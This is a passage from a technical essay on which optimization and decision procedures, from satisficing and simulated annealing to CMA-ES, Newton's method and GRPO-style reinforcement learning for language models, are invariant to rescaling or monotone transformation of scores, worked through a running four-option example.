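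A designer can get the same result without knowing g by using an option as the threshold instead of a number. Rubinstein and Salant (2006) define satisficing this way in *A model of choice from lists*. Their decision maker has a preference order and a threshold option, and takes the first option on the list that is not inferior to the threshold, or the last option if there is none. This definition contains no scores, so no rescaling can affect it. Simon's house seller could do the same by accepting any offer at least as good as keeping the house.

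The threshold can also be a rank. A rule that accepts the top half of the options is invariant, as a quantilizer is. The table applies six acceptance rules to the running example:

| Rule | Original scores | Plus 10 | Times 10 | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of at least 3 | d | a, b, c, d | b, c, d | c, d |
| Within 1 point of the best score | c, d | c, d | d | d |
| Within 40% of the best score | c, d | a, b, c, d | c, d | d |
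| Top 40% of the range from lowest to highest score | c, d | c, d | c, d | d |
| At least as good as c | c, d | c, d | c, d | c, d |
| Top half by rank | c, d | c, d | c, d | c, d |

A rule that accepts any option scoring at least a fixed percentage of the best score doesn't depend on the units, but it does depend on where zero is. Suppose the best score is 3 and the cutoff is 60% of the best score. If we subtract 4 from every score, the best score becomes −1 and the cutoff becomes −0.6, so even the best option fails. Measuring scores from the lowest one makes the rule invariant to all positive affine maps. However, the cutoff then depends on the worst option, so adding an even worse one lowers it and can let more options pass.

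Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, use a threshold to decide when a language model should stop generating replies to a prompt. They reject a fixed reward threshold because typical rewards vary widely between prompts. Their benchmark is the 99th percentile of rewards for the model's replies to the same prompt. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) also makes the threshold depend on the prompt, and finds the best one for each by bisection.

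Kalayci and colleagues' method uses a percentile, which depends only on the order of the rewards, but the rest of the method also depends on their sizes. A reply with reward v below the benchmark κ gets partial credit of 2eᵛ/(eᵛ + e^κ), twice the Bradley–Terry probability that people would prefer it to a reply at the benchmark. If the user sets a target of 0.9, the method can stop at a reply up to about 0.20 points below κ. Doubling all the rewards doubles the differences between replies but leaves this allowance unchanged. The method also estimates the percentile by fitting a curve to the exponentials of the rewards, so the estimate depends on the rewards' sizes too.

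In tests on 200 prompts with four language models and two reward models, this method matched the quality of best-of-n with 15–35% fewer replies at targets of 0.75 and above. The comparison measures the benefit of stopping early, so it doesn't show how much a purely ordinal stopping rule would lose.

### Thresholds on expected values

Transforming the threshold along with the scores may not preserve a procedure's choices if it averages scores before comparing them with the threshold. A satisficer that requires an expected score of at least 2 rejects the even lottery over a and d, but accepts it if we square both the scores and the threshold. Squaring the scores also makes an expected-value maximizer switch from c to that lottery.

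The research project SatisfIA designs AI agents that try to make an expected total equal to a target, called an *aspiration*. An ordinary satisficer only has to reach its threshold, so it may still maximize. The SatisfIA researchers prove that an agent with a correct model of its environment can meet an aspiration exactly when it lies between the lowest and highest expected totals that any policy achieves. Rescaling can therefore make a fixed aspiration impossible to meet. In the running example, an aspiration of 2 is feasible, but halving the scores lowers the maximum to 1.5.

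Even if the aspiration is transformed along with the scores, the set of policies that satisfy it may change. An agent with an aspiration of 2 can take c for certain, an even lottery over b and d, or a lottery that gives d with probability 2/3 and a otherwise. After squaring, the aspiration is 4, which c still meets, but the two lotteries average 5 and 6. A positive affine map applied to both the totals and the aspiration would keep all three policies acceptable.

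An average can also meet a target when no single outcome is close to it. In SatisfIA's example, an agent asked to restore the Earth's average temperature could randomize between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. SatisfIA's algorithm tries to avoid this by mixing less extreme actions. One could instead require a minimum probability of a good enough outcome, such as a 90% chance of c or better. This would also make the rule ordinal.

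The threshold itself may also come from an expected value. Simon shows that a seller who knows the distribution of future offers should accept an offer if it exceeds the expected proceeds from waiting. Kalayci and colleagues use the corresponding rule for repeated draws that each cost k. The best threshold τ is the score at which one more draw would gain, on average, exactly what it costs:

E[max(s − τ, 0)] = k.

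If each draw from the running example costs 0.5, τ is 1.5 and the procedure stops at c or d. If the objective is squared and the cost stays the same, τ is 7 and the procedure stops only at d, which takes four draws on average instead of two. Squaring the cost as well lowers it to 0.25, which raises τ further, to 8. The cost would have to rise to at least 1.25 to restore the original choices.

### Levels and differences

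Squaring the cost fails because the procedure compares the cost with a difference between scores. A satisficer's threshold, by contrast, is a point on the scale, and g maps it to another point. A positive affine map as + b multiplies every difference by a, so multiplying the cost by a restores the original behavior. But a curved map stretches equal differences by different amounts at different points on the scale, so usually no single new cost restores it.

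*Simulated annealing* is a search method with a setting of this kind, its temperature. Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi (1983), in *Optimization by Simulated Annealing*, based the method on an algorithm for simulating physical systems at a given temperature. It repeatedly proposes a change to the current option and accepts every improvement. It accepts a change for the worse with probability exp(−Δ/T), where Δ is the drop in score and T is the temperature, which falls during the search. Accepting some worse changes allows the search to leave an option that is better than its neighbors but not the best overall.

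At temperature 1, the method accepts a move from d to c or from b to a with probability 0.368, because each lowers the score by 1. Squaring the scores increases the first drop to 5 and leaves the second at 1, so the probabilities become 0.007 and 0.368. Raising the temperature to 5 restores the first probability to 0.368 but raises the second to 0.819.

Burke and Bykov (2012), in *The Late Acceptance Hill-Climbing Heuristic*, compare this rule with three others. They state the rules for costs, but the same rules work for scores with the directions reversed:

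| Method | Accepts a worse candidate if | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold accepting | The drop in score is at most T | Difference |
| Great deluge | Its score is at least a "water level" B, which rises during the search | Level |
| Late acceptance | It is at least as good as the current option was a fixed number of steps earlier | Number of steps |

Late acceptance only compares scores, so rescaling doesn't affect it. For the other methods, Burke and Bykov suggest rescaling the schedule of temperatures, thresholds or levels to match the transformed objective. This works exactly for the great deluge, since applying g to every level preserves every decision. It generally fails for threshold accepting, which with T = 1 allows the move from d to c but not from c to a. After squaring, the first move loses 5 points and the second only 4, so any threshold that allows the first also allows the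 second.

Even for the great deluge, the designer has to know g. The standard schedule changes the level in equal steps, and a nonlinear g makes those steps unequal. Burke and Bykov consider it hardly possible to find the right schedule by trial and error when the form of g is unknown.

A number stated in the objective's units therefore usually breaks invariance unless the designer transforms it too. That remedy works for every monotone transformation only when the number is a level of the objective rather than a difference between levels. Temperatures are differences, and so is the threshold in a rule that stops a search when the latest improvement is below 0.01. The ends of a clipping range are levels. In the example, a ceiling of 3 doesn't change the original scores, but it makes c and d tie after the scores are squared. Squaring the ceiling to 9 removes the tie.

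### Exceptions to the rule

A procedure with a setting in the objective's units can still give the same result after some transformations. If the threshold is zero, multiplying the scores by a positive constant or cubing them changes no verdict, because neither operation changes a score's sign. With any threshold, a particular map may happen to move no score across it. In the running example, a threshold of 2 accepts c and d both before and after squaring.

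Initial values are another setting that is easy to overlook. A program that looks for the maximum might start with a "best score so far" of 0, and would then find nothing if every score were negative. Late acceptance also needs initial values for its list of earlier costs. Burke and Bykov note that arbitrary numbers cause only a short delay, in which the search accepts or rejects moves indiscriminately until real costs replace them. But whether it accepts or rejects them depends on the scale of the costs. Filling the list with the cost of the starting solution makes the method strictly invariant.

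A setting without units doesn't guarantee invariance either, as the rule based on a percentage of the best score shows. In their annealing experiments, Burke and Bykov chose a starting temperature at which the method accepted 85% of non-improving moves, then repeatedly multiplied the temperature by a fixed factor. Doubling all costs doubles every temperature, so the acceptance probabilities stay the same. A nonlinear increasing transformation still changes them, because the temperatures are scaled only to the typical cost difference at the start.

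### Rejecting every option

The main advantage of a fixed threshold is that it can reject every option. Suppose all four scores in the example fall by 100. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 now rejects all four options, which is the right response if the fall reflects a real loss of value. A rule that uses only the ranks of the available options must still accept d if it did before, because the ranks have not changed.

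A designer who fixes a threshold must also decide what happens when no option meets it. In that case, Turner and Tadepalli's satisficer gives every option probability 0, so something else must determine what the agent does. Rubinstein and Salant's chooses the last option on the list. Simon suggests searching for more options or lowering the aspiration level.

Lowering the threshold by a fixed amount can bring back sensitivity to scale. Suppose d is unavailable and an agent lowers its threshold from 3 in steps of 2 until an option passes. The first step takes the threshold to 1, where both b and c pass. If the objective is squared, the threshold starts at 9 and falls to 7, 5 and then 3, where only c passes. The agent could avoid this by lowering its threshold to the value of the next option on a fixed list of benchmarks.

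A rule can reject every option without a cardinal scale by comparing them with a benchmark option from outside the list. A seller who compares offers with keeping the house may turn them all down, and that decision depends only on how the seller ranks the options. A cutoff set at a percentile of a reference distribution can also reject a whole batch of unlucky draws, but it gives less protection because it falls if the reference distribution gets worse.

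A fixed number is the better choice when its meaning is stable and no suitable benchmark option exists, as with a legal limit on a measured dose. Scores from reward models trained on comparisons between replies to the same prompt rarely have a stable meaning, because such data leave an unknown constant in each prompt's scores. A score of 3 may then mark an excellent reply to one prompt and a poor reply to another. Comparing each reply with a stock refusal, which Wang and colleagues used as a reference for harmlessness, cancels the constant and still allows the system to reject every other reply. The reward model only has to score a reply above the refusal when it is better than refusing, and below it when it is worse.

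## Evolution strategies, simplex search and gradient methods

When the options are points in a continuous space, such as the possible shapes of an aircraft wing, a search procedure can also use how steeply the score changes. Evolution strategies and the Nelder–Mead simplex method use only which points score higher. Gradient methods follow the slope of the objective, which a strictly increasing map changes. Many of these methods minimize a *loss*, which is the same as maximizing its negative.

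### One generation of CMA-ES

An *evolution strategy* samples points around its current best guess, moves the guess towards the better ones and repeats. The best-known version is CMA-ES, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. It samples from a normal distribution with a mean m, a step size σ that sets the overall spread, and a covariance matrix C that sets the shape of the spread. Loshchilov (2015), in *LM-CMA*, gives the standard algorithm. In n dimensions, one generation works as follows:

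1. Draw λ points from the normal distribution with mean m and covariance σ²C. By default, λ is 4 plus 3 ln n, rounded down, or 10 points in ten dimensions.
2. Score the points and sort them from best to worst.
3. Keep the better half, μ points, and make their weighted average the new mean. The weight of the i-th best point is proportional to ln(μ + 1/2) − ln i. With μ = 5, the weights are about 0.46, 0.27, 0.16, 0.09 and 0.03.
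4. Add the latest move of the mean to a fading sum of earlier moves. If this sum is longer than random selection would make it, the moves have mostly agreed in direction, so increase σ. If it is shorter, decrease σ.
5. Mix into C the directions of the recent moves and of the selected points, so that later samples spread further in directions that have worked.

The procedure uses scores only in the second step. The formula fixes the weights in advance, and the later steps use only the positions of the sorted points. The entire search path is therefore invariant to strictly increasing maps, by the induction argument for procedures that choose their own queries.

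If a generation consisted of the four options in the running example, the weights would be 0.80 for d and 0.20 for c. The new mean would lie 80% of the way from c to d, with or without squaring.

### Selection by score

Many early genetic algorithms used *fitness-proportional selection*, which picks each parent with probability proportional to its score. In the running example, b, c and d get probabilities 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, and a is never picked. Squaring the scores changes these to 1/14, 4/14 and 9/14. Adding 10 to the original scores makes the probabilities almost equal, between 0.22 and 0.28. Only multiplying all scores by a positive constant leaves the probabilities unchanged.

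Other selection rules occupy other steps on the ladder of transformations:

| Selection rule | What it uses | What leaves it unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-proportional | Ratios of scores | Positive scaling |
| Fitness-uniform | Position between the lowest and highest score | Positive affine maps |
| CMA-ES | Order of scores | Strictly increasing maps |
| Frequency fitness assignment | Whether scores are equal | All one-to-one maps |

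Fitness-uniform selection picks points so that their scores spread evenly over the range found in the population. The last rule in the table ignores even the order of the scores. *Frequency Fitness Assignment* (Weise, Wu and colleagues, 2020) studies a search that prefers points whose scores have occurred least often so far. The search doesn't favor high scores, but it records the best point it finds. Reversing the order of the scores doesn't affect the search, and neither does encrypting them. When Weise and colleagues replaced the scores with their MD5 checksums, which look like random numbers, the algorithm behaved exactly as before.

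In experiments on strings of s bits, with the number of ones as the score, the frequency-based version of a simple evolutionary algorithm needed about s² ln s evaluations. The ordinary version, which uses the order of the scores, needs a number that grows like s ln s. The Trap problem relabels the same scores so that their order leads away from the optimum. The ordinary algorithm's expected time then grows like sˢ, while the frequency-based version still needed about s² ln s evaluations. Ignoring order can therefore make a search much faster when order misleads, though it slows the search when order is a good guide. The frequency-based method also requires many points to share a score. If every point has its own, the search becomes almost a random walk.

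### Convergence proofs for a whole class of functions

Because the search path is invariant, a proof that a rank-based algorithm converges on one function also covers every strictly increasing transformation of that function. Auger and Hansen extend this to *scaling-invariant* functions, where scaling all points about the optimum by the same factor preserves their order by function value. These include every increasing function of a norm and some functions for which the set of points better than a given point is not convex.

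For a family of simple evolution strategies on scaling-invariant functions, the position relative to the optimum divided by the step size forms a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its current one. If the chain is stable in a suitable sense, the algorithm converges linearly, meaning that the distance to the optimum shrinks by a constant factor per step in the long run.

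Invariance also makes convergence harder to prove. Many proofs show that each step improves the objective by some minimum amount, but no minimum can hold for a whole class of transformations, because some make the gain arbitrarily small. Glasmachers instead measures progress by the volume of the set of points that are better than the current one. If the loss in two dimensions is ‖x‖², the points better than x form a disk with area π‖x‖², and any increasing transformation of the loss leaves this disk unchanged.

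Using this measure, Glasmachers analyzes the (1+1) evolution strategy, which samples one new point per step and keeps the better of the new and current points. The strategy increases its step size after a success and decreases it after a failure, to keep the success rate near one in five. Glasmachers proves when the strategy is certain to approach a critical point and when it may get stuck early.

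The speed of convergence is invariant only when we measure it by position. If the distance to the optimum halves every ten steps, a loss equal to the squared distance falls by a factor of 4 over those steps, and a loss equal to the fourth power of the distance falls by a factor of 16. A rule that stops the search once the loss is below 10⁻⁸ would therefore stop at different times for the two losses. This cutoff is another setting in the objective's units, like a satisficer's threshold.

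### Nelder–Mead simplex search

The Nelder–Mead method maintains a simplex of n + 1 corners in n dimensions, such as a triangle in two. It reflects the worst corner through the center of the others. If the new point is better than every corner, the method tries a point further in the same direction. If the new point is worse than all the remaining corners, the method tries a point closer to the center. If that fails, it shrinks the whole simplex towards its best corner.

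Nelder–Mead chooses each move only by comparing objective values, and the size of the move depends on the positions of the simplex's corners. The method is therefore invariant to strictly increasing transformations of the objective, as Auger and Hansen note. But a common stopping rule, which ends the search when the objective values at the corners are nearly equal, is not invariant.

### Gradient steps

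Let f be a differentiable objective and g a differentiable, strictly increasing map. By the chain rule,

∇(g∘f)(x) = g′(f(x)) · ∇f(x).

Applying g to the objective multiplies the gradient by g′, so the gradient keeps its direction wherever g′ is positive. In *gradient flow*, a point moves continuously with a velocity equal to the gradient. The transformed flow follows the same curve at a speed multiplied by g′.

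A strictly increasing map can still have g′ = 0 at isolated values, as g(s) = s³ does at zero. If a gradient flow that maximizes the cube of a score starts where the score is negative, it slows down so much that the score never reaches zero, even if the flow on the original score passes through zero.

Ordinary gradient methods take discrete steps of η∇f, where η is a fixed learning rate. Replacing f with g(f) multiplies the gradient by g′, which changes where each step lands. In several dimensions, the gradient at the new point may have a different direction, so the search can leave the original path.

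Even in one dimension, a transformation of the loss can determine whether gradient descent works. The loss f(x) = x²/2 has gradient x, so with a learning rate of η = 0.5, every step halves x. A search that starts at 1 is within 10⁻³⁰ of the minimum after 100 steps. Squaring the loss gives x⁴/4, with gradient x³. From the same start, 100 steps leave x at about 0.1, because the gradient becomes tiny near the minimum. From x = 3, the first step goes to −10.5 and the second to about 568. A smaller learning rate would prevent this divergence but make progress near the minimum even slower.

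Dividing the gradient by its length removes the factor g′ wherever it is positive, so normalized steps are invariant if the schedule of step lengths doesn't depend on the scores. The lengths have to shrink, because steps of fixed length eventually jump back and forth across the optimum. Adam instead divides by a running average of recent gradient sizes. This cancels a constant factor, though not exactly, because Adam adds a small constant to the denominator. It doesn't cancel a factor that changes from step to step.

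As with averages, the map has to act on the whole objective. Applying it to each training example's loss before summing multiplies each example's gradient by its own factor g′, which can change the direction of the total gradient.

### Newton's method

Newton's method also uses the matrix of second derivatives H, called the *Hessian*, and takes the step −H⁻¹∇f. On a quadratic function, this leads straight to the minimum. Differentiating g∘f twice gives the Hessian

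g′H + g″ · ∇f∇fᵀ.

The second term is a single column times a single row. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the inverse of a matrix after such a change:

(A + uvᵀ)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ − A⁻¹uvᵀA⁻¹/(1 + vᵀA⁻¹u).

Write r = g″/g′ and q = ∇fᵀH⁻¹∇f. The factor g′ cancels between the Hessian and the gradient, so the new step is −(H + r∇f∇fᵀ)⁻¹∇f. Applying the formula with A = H, u = r∇f and v = ∇f gives

(H + r∇f∇fᵀ)⁻¹∇f = H⁻¹∇f · (1 − rq/(1 + rq)) = H⁻¹∇f/(1 + rq).

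Newton's step on g∘f is therefore the original step divided by 1 + rq. An affine g has r = 0 and leaves the step unchanged. Any other g can change the step's length or reverse it, but the step stays on the same line. If 1 + rq = 0, the new Hessian has no inverse, so the step does not exist.

Suppose f is a quadratic loss with a single minimum, where f = 0. Then q = 2f, and for the map g(f) = fᵏ the divisor is 2k − 1:

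| Loss | Newton's step |
|---|---|
| f | Reaches the minimum at once |
| f² | Goes one third of the way |
| √f | Does not exist |
| log f | Goes the same distance in the opposite direction |

All four losses rank points in the same order, but on the last one Newton's method doubles its distance from the minimum with every step. Choosing the best point on the whole line, in either direction, would restore invariance if 1 + rq is not zero, because finding that point requires only comparisons.

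L-BFGS, a common method for large problems, estimates second derivatives from differences between gradients at successive points. A curved transformation g multiplies those gradients by different factors g′, so even the line along which the method searches can change. As Loshchilov describes, L-BFGS also accepts a step only if the loss falls by at least a set fraction of the fall predicted from the slope, and a curved transformation changes the actual and predicted falls by different factors.

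### The Rubber Ruler Test

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, tested six complete algorithms for invariance. Their *Rubber Ruler Test* applies a random strictly increasing map to each function's scores and reruns the algorithms with the same seeds. The test first rescales the scores to run from about 0 to 1, then bends them with a smooth curve whose slope is always positive because it is the exponential of a random function.

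The researchers used 24 standard benchmark functions in ten dimensions, with ten test versions of each, for a total of 240 instances. They grouped the algorithms into three pairs:

| Pair | How it uses scores | Shift in relative performance |
|---|---|---|
| BIPOP CMA-ES, Adaptive Nelder–Mead | Order only | 0 |
| SHADE, L-SHADE | Order to select points, sizes of improvements to tune parameters | 0.25 |
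| BOBYQA, Dual Annealing | Values throughout the search | 0.80 |

Relative performance is the probability that a run of one algorithm finds a better point than a run of the other algorithm in the pair, counting ties as half. The researchers estimated it from 31 runs of each algorithm on each instance. The last column gives the change in this probability, divided by its standard deviation across the 240 test instances. A shift of 0.80 is almost as large as the typical difference between instances.

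For the rank-based pair, the probability was identical on all 240 instances. That alone wouldn't prove invariance, because the two algorithms could improve or deteriorate together, but none of the 14,880 runs on the transformed instances differed from its original in best result, number of evaluations or number of restarts. Tanaka and colleagues had to switch off the stopping rules that used scores to get this match. With other parameter settings, up to 2.5% of the Nelder–Mead runs and 0.5% of the CMA-ES runs differed, which they attribute to rounding that merged two close scores into one.

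Most of the shift in the value-based pair, BOBYQA and Dual Annealing, came from changing the units of the scores. Linear rescaling alone shifted their relative performance by 0.65, compared with 0.09 for the mixed pair. BOBYQA fits a quadratic surface to the scores and doesn't depend on their units, but Dual Annealing is a form of simulated annealing, whose temperature is in those units. After rescaling, BOBYQA's average chance of beating Dual Annealing rose from 51% to 72%.

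The test was meant mainly to examine models that predict which algorithm will do better on a function. Tanaka and colleagues trained one on 59 features computed from the positions and scores of 500 sampled points, with the scores already rescaled to a standard range. They measured its accuracy by R², the share of the variation that the predictions explain. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

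For the rank-based pair, R² fell from 0.85 on the original instances to 0.23 on the transformed ones, although the algorithms behaved exactly as before. A second model used only the 36 of the first model's features that increasing maps leave unchanged, and its R² was 0.45 on both sets. Replacing the scores with ranks before computing all the features gave 0.66 on both. When the model had features computed from both the raw scores and the ranks, R² still fell from 0.85 to 0.25.

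Ranks are the right input only if the algorithms use ranks. For the value-based pair, rank features gave an R² of −0.95 on the transformed instances, because ranking removed the information that determined which algorithm would win. No model could predict performance on functions missing from its training data; every R² there was negative. The size of the gaps between scores probably helped the first model partly by letting it identify which of the 24 functions was being optimized.

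### Noisy scores

If evaluations are noisy, CMA-ES sorts the points by unreliable scores. The usual remedy, *explicit averaging*, is to evaluate each point K times and sort by the averages. This breaks invariance, as in the earlier example with options x and y.

Averaging also works only if the noise has a finite mean. In *Theoretical Analysis of Explicit Averaging and Novel Sign Averaging in Comparison-Based Search*, Daiki Morinaga and Youhei Akimoto analyze noise from stable distributions, a family that includes the normal distribution and others with far more extreme values. A parameter α between 0 and 2 describes the tails. The normal distribution has α = 2, and lower values mean heavier tails. Averaging K readings multiplies the spread of the noise by K raised to the power 1/α − 1. With 100 readings, the spread falls to a tenth if α = 2 and to about a fifth if α = 1.5. It stays the same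 if α = 1 and becomes 100 times larger if α = 0.5.

A strictly increasing map can make harmless noise harmful. Suppose the noise in each reading follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. Averaging works well on these readings, but if we replace each reading z with exp(z), the mean becomes infinite and the averages do not converge.

*Sign averaging*, which averages only the signs of pairwise comparisons between readings, keeps the invariance. Morinaga and Akimoto prove that, with enough readings, it identifies the point with the better median under two conditions. The first is that the median of the difference between the two points' readings equals the difference between their medians, which holds if the noise is symmetric or has the same distribution at every point. The second is that readings close to each median are possible. Adding a little random noise can ensure this.

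Let D be the probability that the better point wins a single comparison minus the probability that it loses. With K readings of each point, the chance of choosing the worse point is at most exp(−KD²/2). If the better point wins 60% of comparisons and loses 40%, D is 0.2, and 150 readings of each point are enough for 95% confidence.

Sign averaging works whenever these conditions hold after some increasing rescaling of the readings. Such a rescaling can make symmetric noise asymmetric, but it changes neither the signs nor which point has the better median.

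When no such rescaling exists, the method can fail. The earlier lotteries A, B and C, which beat one another in a cycle, have medians of 4, 6 and 5, and A wins most comparisons with B despite its lower median. Morinaga and Akimoto turn such comparisons into a ranking by counting how many other points each point loses to, and they divide the CMA-ES weights of tied points equally among them.

They tested both methods on three noisy functions in 20 dimensions, with 1, 10 or 50 readings per point. With normal noise, the two methods reached almost the same precision. With α = 0.5, more readings made explicit averaging worse but improved sign averaging if the noise was symmetric. With an asymmetric distribution that violated the first condition, more readings still improved sign averaging on two of the three functions.

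Even when sign averaging works perfectly, it picks the point with the better median, which may have the worse mean.

### The cost in speed

When the noise is normal and the difference between two points is small, sign averaging needs about 57% more readings (a factor of π/2) than explicit averaging to be equally reliable. This follows from Morinaga and Akimoto's approximations for large K, in which both methods improve with the square root of the number of readings.

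Without noise, the minimum number of comparisons needed to locate an optimum to a given precision in each dimension grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. Each comparison has two outcomes, leaving ties aside, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ cases. Locating an optimum to within a thousandth of the search range in each of ten dimensions means distinguishing 10³⁰ cells, which takes at least 100 comparisons. Glasmachers cites a matching result for the (1+1) evolution strategy, whose rate of convergence on convex quadratic functions is inversely proportional to the number of dimensions.

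Methods that use exact function values can do much better than those that use only rankings if the objective has a simple form. A quadratic function in ten dimensions has 66 coefficients, so 66 well-chosen evaluations determine the function, including its optimum. After an unknown increasing transformation, the function is no longer quadratic, so this shortcut fails.

Glasmachers says that gradient methods are usually more efficient than evolution strategies on smooth problems when gradients are available. A procedure that can only query scores has to estimate each gradient from small differences between them, which takes at least n + 1 evaluations in n dimensions. In 10,000 dimensions, one gradient takes 10,001 evaluations, while a default generation of CMA-ES takes 31 but provides much less information. Loshchilov found that a version of CMA-ES designed for large problems performed comparably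 to L-BFGS when only scores were available. Auger and Hansen cite experiments on three functions in which a simple evolution strategy needed a quarter as many evaluations as a method that looks for the best point along random lines, mainly because it didn't have to search each line.

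## Policy-gradient training with standardized or ranked rewards

A language model's replies are strings of words, so their scores have no gradient. But the probability of each reply changes smoothly with the model's parameters, and *policy-gradient* methods use this to raise the average score of the model's replies.

### The policy gradient

The average score of a policy π is Σ π(x)s(x), so its gradient with respect to the parameters is Σ s(x)∇π(x). Since ∇π(x) = π(x)∇log π(x), this equals

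E_π[s(x) · ∇log π(x)].

Moving the parameters along the vector ∇log π(x) makes reply x more likely. A program can estimate the gradient by sampling replies and averaging these vectors, each weighted by its reply's score.

Subtracting a fixed number b from every score leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the probabilities add up to 1 and so E_π[b · ∇log π(x)] = b · ∇Σ π(x) = 0. If b is close to the average score, subtracting it makes the gradient estimate less noisy, and s(x) − b estimates the reply's *advantage*, or how much better it is than the policy's average. Training raises the probability of replies with positive advantages and lowers the probability of the rest.

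PPO usually trains a second model to estimate b. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which instead samples a group of replies to the same prompt and uses their mean reward as b. In *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) derive the method and point out that every word of a reply receives the same advantage, whether or not it contributed to the result.

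### Standardizing within a group

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of G replies with rewards r₁, …, r_G, reply i has advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean)/(standard deviation).

If all the rewards are equal, all the advantages are zero. The other parts of the method, a limit on update size and a KL penalty, do not use the rewards.

Vojnovic and Yun (2025) note in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that a positive affine map of the rewards cancels out of this formula. The map can differ from prompt to prompt because GRPO standardizes each group separately. The invariance is exact only if the program divides by the standard deviation alone. Many programs add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, and because this constant does not scale with the rewards, rescaling them can change the result.

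If the four options in the running example form a group, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Squaring the scores changes these to −1, −0.71, 0.14 and 1.57. Cubing them makes c's advantage negative, because c scores 8 and the mean is 9, so training pushes c's probability down instead of up.

In general, only affine maps preserve the advantages in every group. For three different rewards in a group, the ratio of the gaps between their advantages equals the ratio of the gaps between the rewards themselves, so a map that preserves the advantages in every group must also preserve all such ratios. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) uses the sensitivity to non-affine maps to separate the good candidates more sharply, by applying a strictly increasing power function to a group's scores.

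GRPO is invariant to every strictly increasing transformation of the reward when answers are scored only as right or wrong, because any such transformation of two values matches an affine one. It is also invariant for groups of two replies, since Vojnovic and Yun show that the better reply always gets an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1.

### Dropping the division

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Adding a constant to a prompt's rewards still leaves its advantages unchanged, but multiplying the rewards by 3 triples the advantages.

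The division also changes the relative weight of each prompt in training. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) study right-or-wrong rewards. Let p be the probability that the model answers a prompt correctly. Without the division, training performs gradient ascent on the average of p over the prompts. With the division and large groups, it performs gradient ascent on the average of 2 arcsin √p.

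This function is strictly increasing, so both versions rank policies the same way on a single question. But it is nonlinear and is applied before averaging over questions, so it can reverse the ranking of two policies' averages. For example, a policy that answers each of two questions correctly with probability 0.6 has an average of 0.6, while one with probabilities 0.15 and 1 has an average of 0.575. After the arcsine transformation, the second policy has the higher average, 1.97 to 1.77. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any such transformation to p itself. They add that the choice doesn't affect the optimum if the model is flexible enough to answer every question correctly.

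The arcsine function is steepest near 0 and 1, so dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to very hard and very easy problems. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated the effect of this division on 215,608 math problems with known success rates. The share of gradient weight on extreme problems rose from 13.9% to 24.7%. With or without the division, a group whose answers are all right or all wrong provides no training signal, and this would be 44% of groups of eight on these problems.

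The division sometimes matters little. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on school-level math for 80 steps and found that different normalizations changed its accuracy by about as much as different random seeds did. But in *GDPO* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to call software tools from two rewards, one for correct calls and one for correct formatting. With the division, 76% of its outputs had the right format, and without it none did. The paper's proposed method standardizes each reward separately before adding them, which raised the figure to 81%. With this method, changing the units of one reward also no longer changes the balance between the two.

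### Ranks instead of scores

*Group Ordinal Policy Optimization* (GOPO), which Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) propose in *GOPO*, replaces the standardized rewards with ranks. The best reply in a group gets an advantage of 2, the worst gets −2, and the others are evenly spaced between them. If ρ is a reply's rank, with 1 for the best, its advantage is

A = 2 − 4(ρ − 1)/(G − 1).

The table shows the advantages of a, b, c and d under all three methods:

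| Method | Original scores | Squared scores | Maps that leave the advantages unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | −3.5, −2.5, 0.5, 5.5 | Adding a constant |
| GRPO | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −1, −0.71, 0.14, 1.57 | Positive affine |
| GOPO | −2, −0.67, 0.67, 2 | −2, −0.67, 0.67, 2 | Strictly increasing |

GOPO is invariant over a whole training run, by the same induction as for evolution strategies.

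Choi and colleagues do not state how to rank tied replies. Breaking ties at random would give eight equally good replies advantages from −2 to 2, while giving them their average rank would set all eight advantages to zero.

They argue for ranks on the usual ground that reward models learn from comparisons. Ranks also limit the damage from a single extreme score. If a reward model wrongly gives one of eight replies an enormous score, GRPO's advantages approach 2.65 for that reply and −0.38 for each of the other seven, which erases the differences among the seven. GOPO gives the overrated reply an advantage of 2, and the other seven keep their order and spacing.

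### A moving win rate

A reply with rank ρ beats G − ρ of its G − 1 groupmates, so we can rewrite its advantage as

A = 4 · (G − ρ)/(G − 1) − 2,

or 4 times the share of groupmates it beats, minus 2. The groupmates are independent samples from the current policy. As the group grows, this share approaches the probability that the reply beats another sample from that policy. For smaller groups it equals this probability on average, leaving ties aside.

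Each update therefore does gradient ascent on the new policy's win rate against the current one, apart from the KL penalty and the limit on step size. The updated policy then becomes the opponent, so the win rate starts again at 1/2, however much the model has improved. Training on quantiles of a fixed reference distribution loses its signal once almost every reply beats the reference, but GOPO's signal doesn't fade in this way.

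A higher win rate can come with a lower expected reward. Suppose a model can write in only two styles. The first always produces replies as good as c, and the second produces replies as good as d 60% of the time and as good as a the other 40%. The first style has an average score of 2 and the second 1.8, so training on expected reward favors the first. GOPO favors the second, which wins 60% of comparisons between them.

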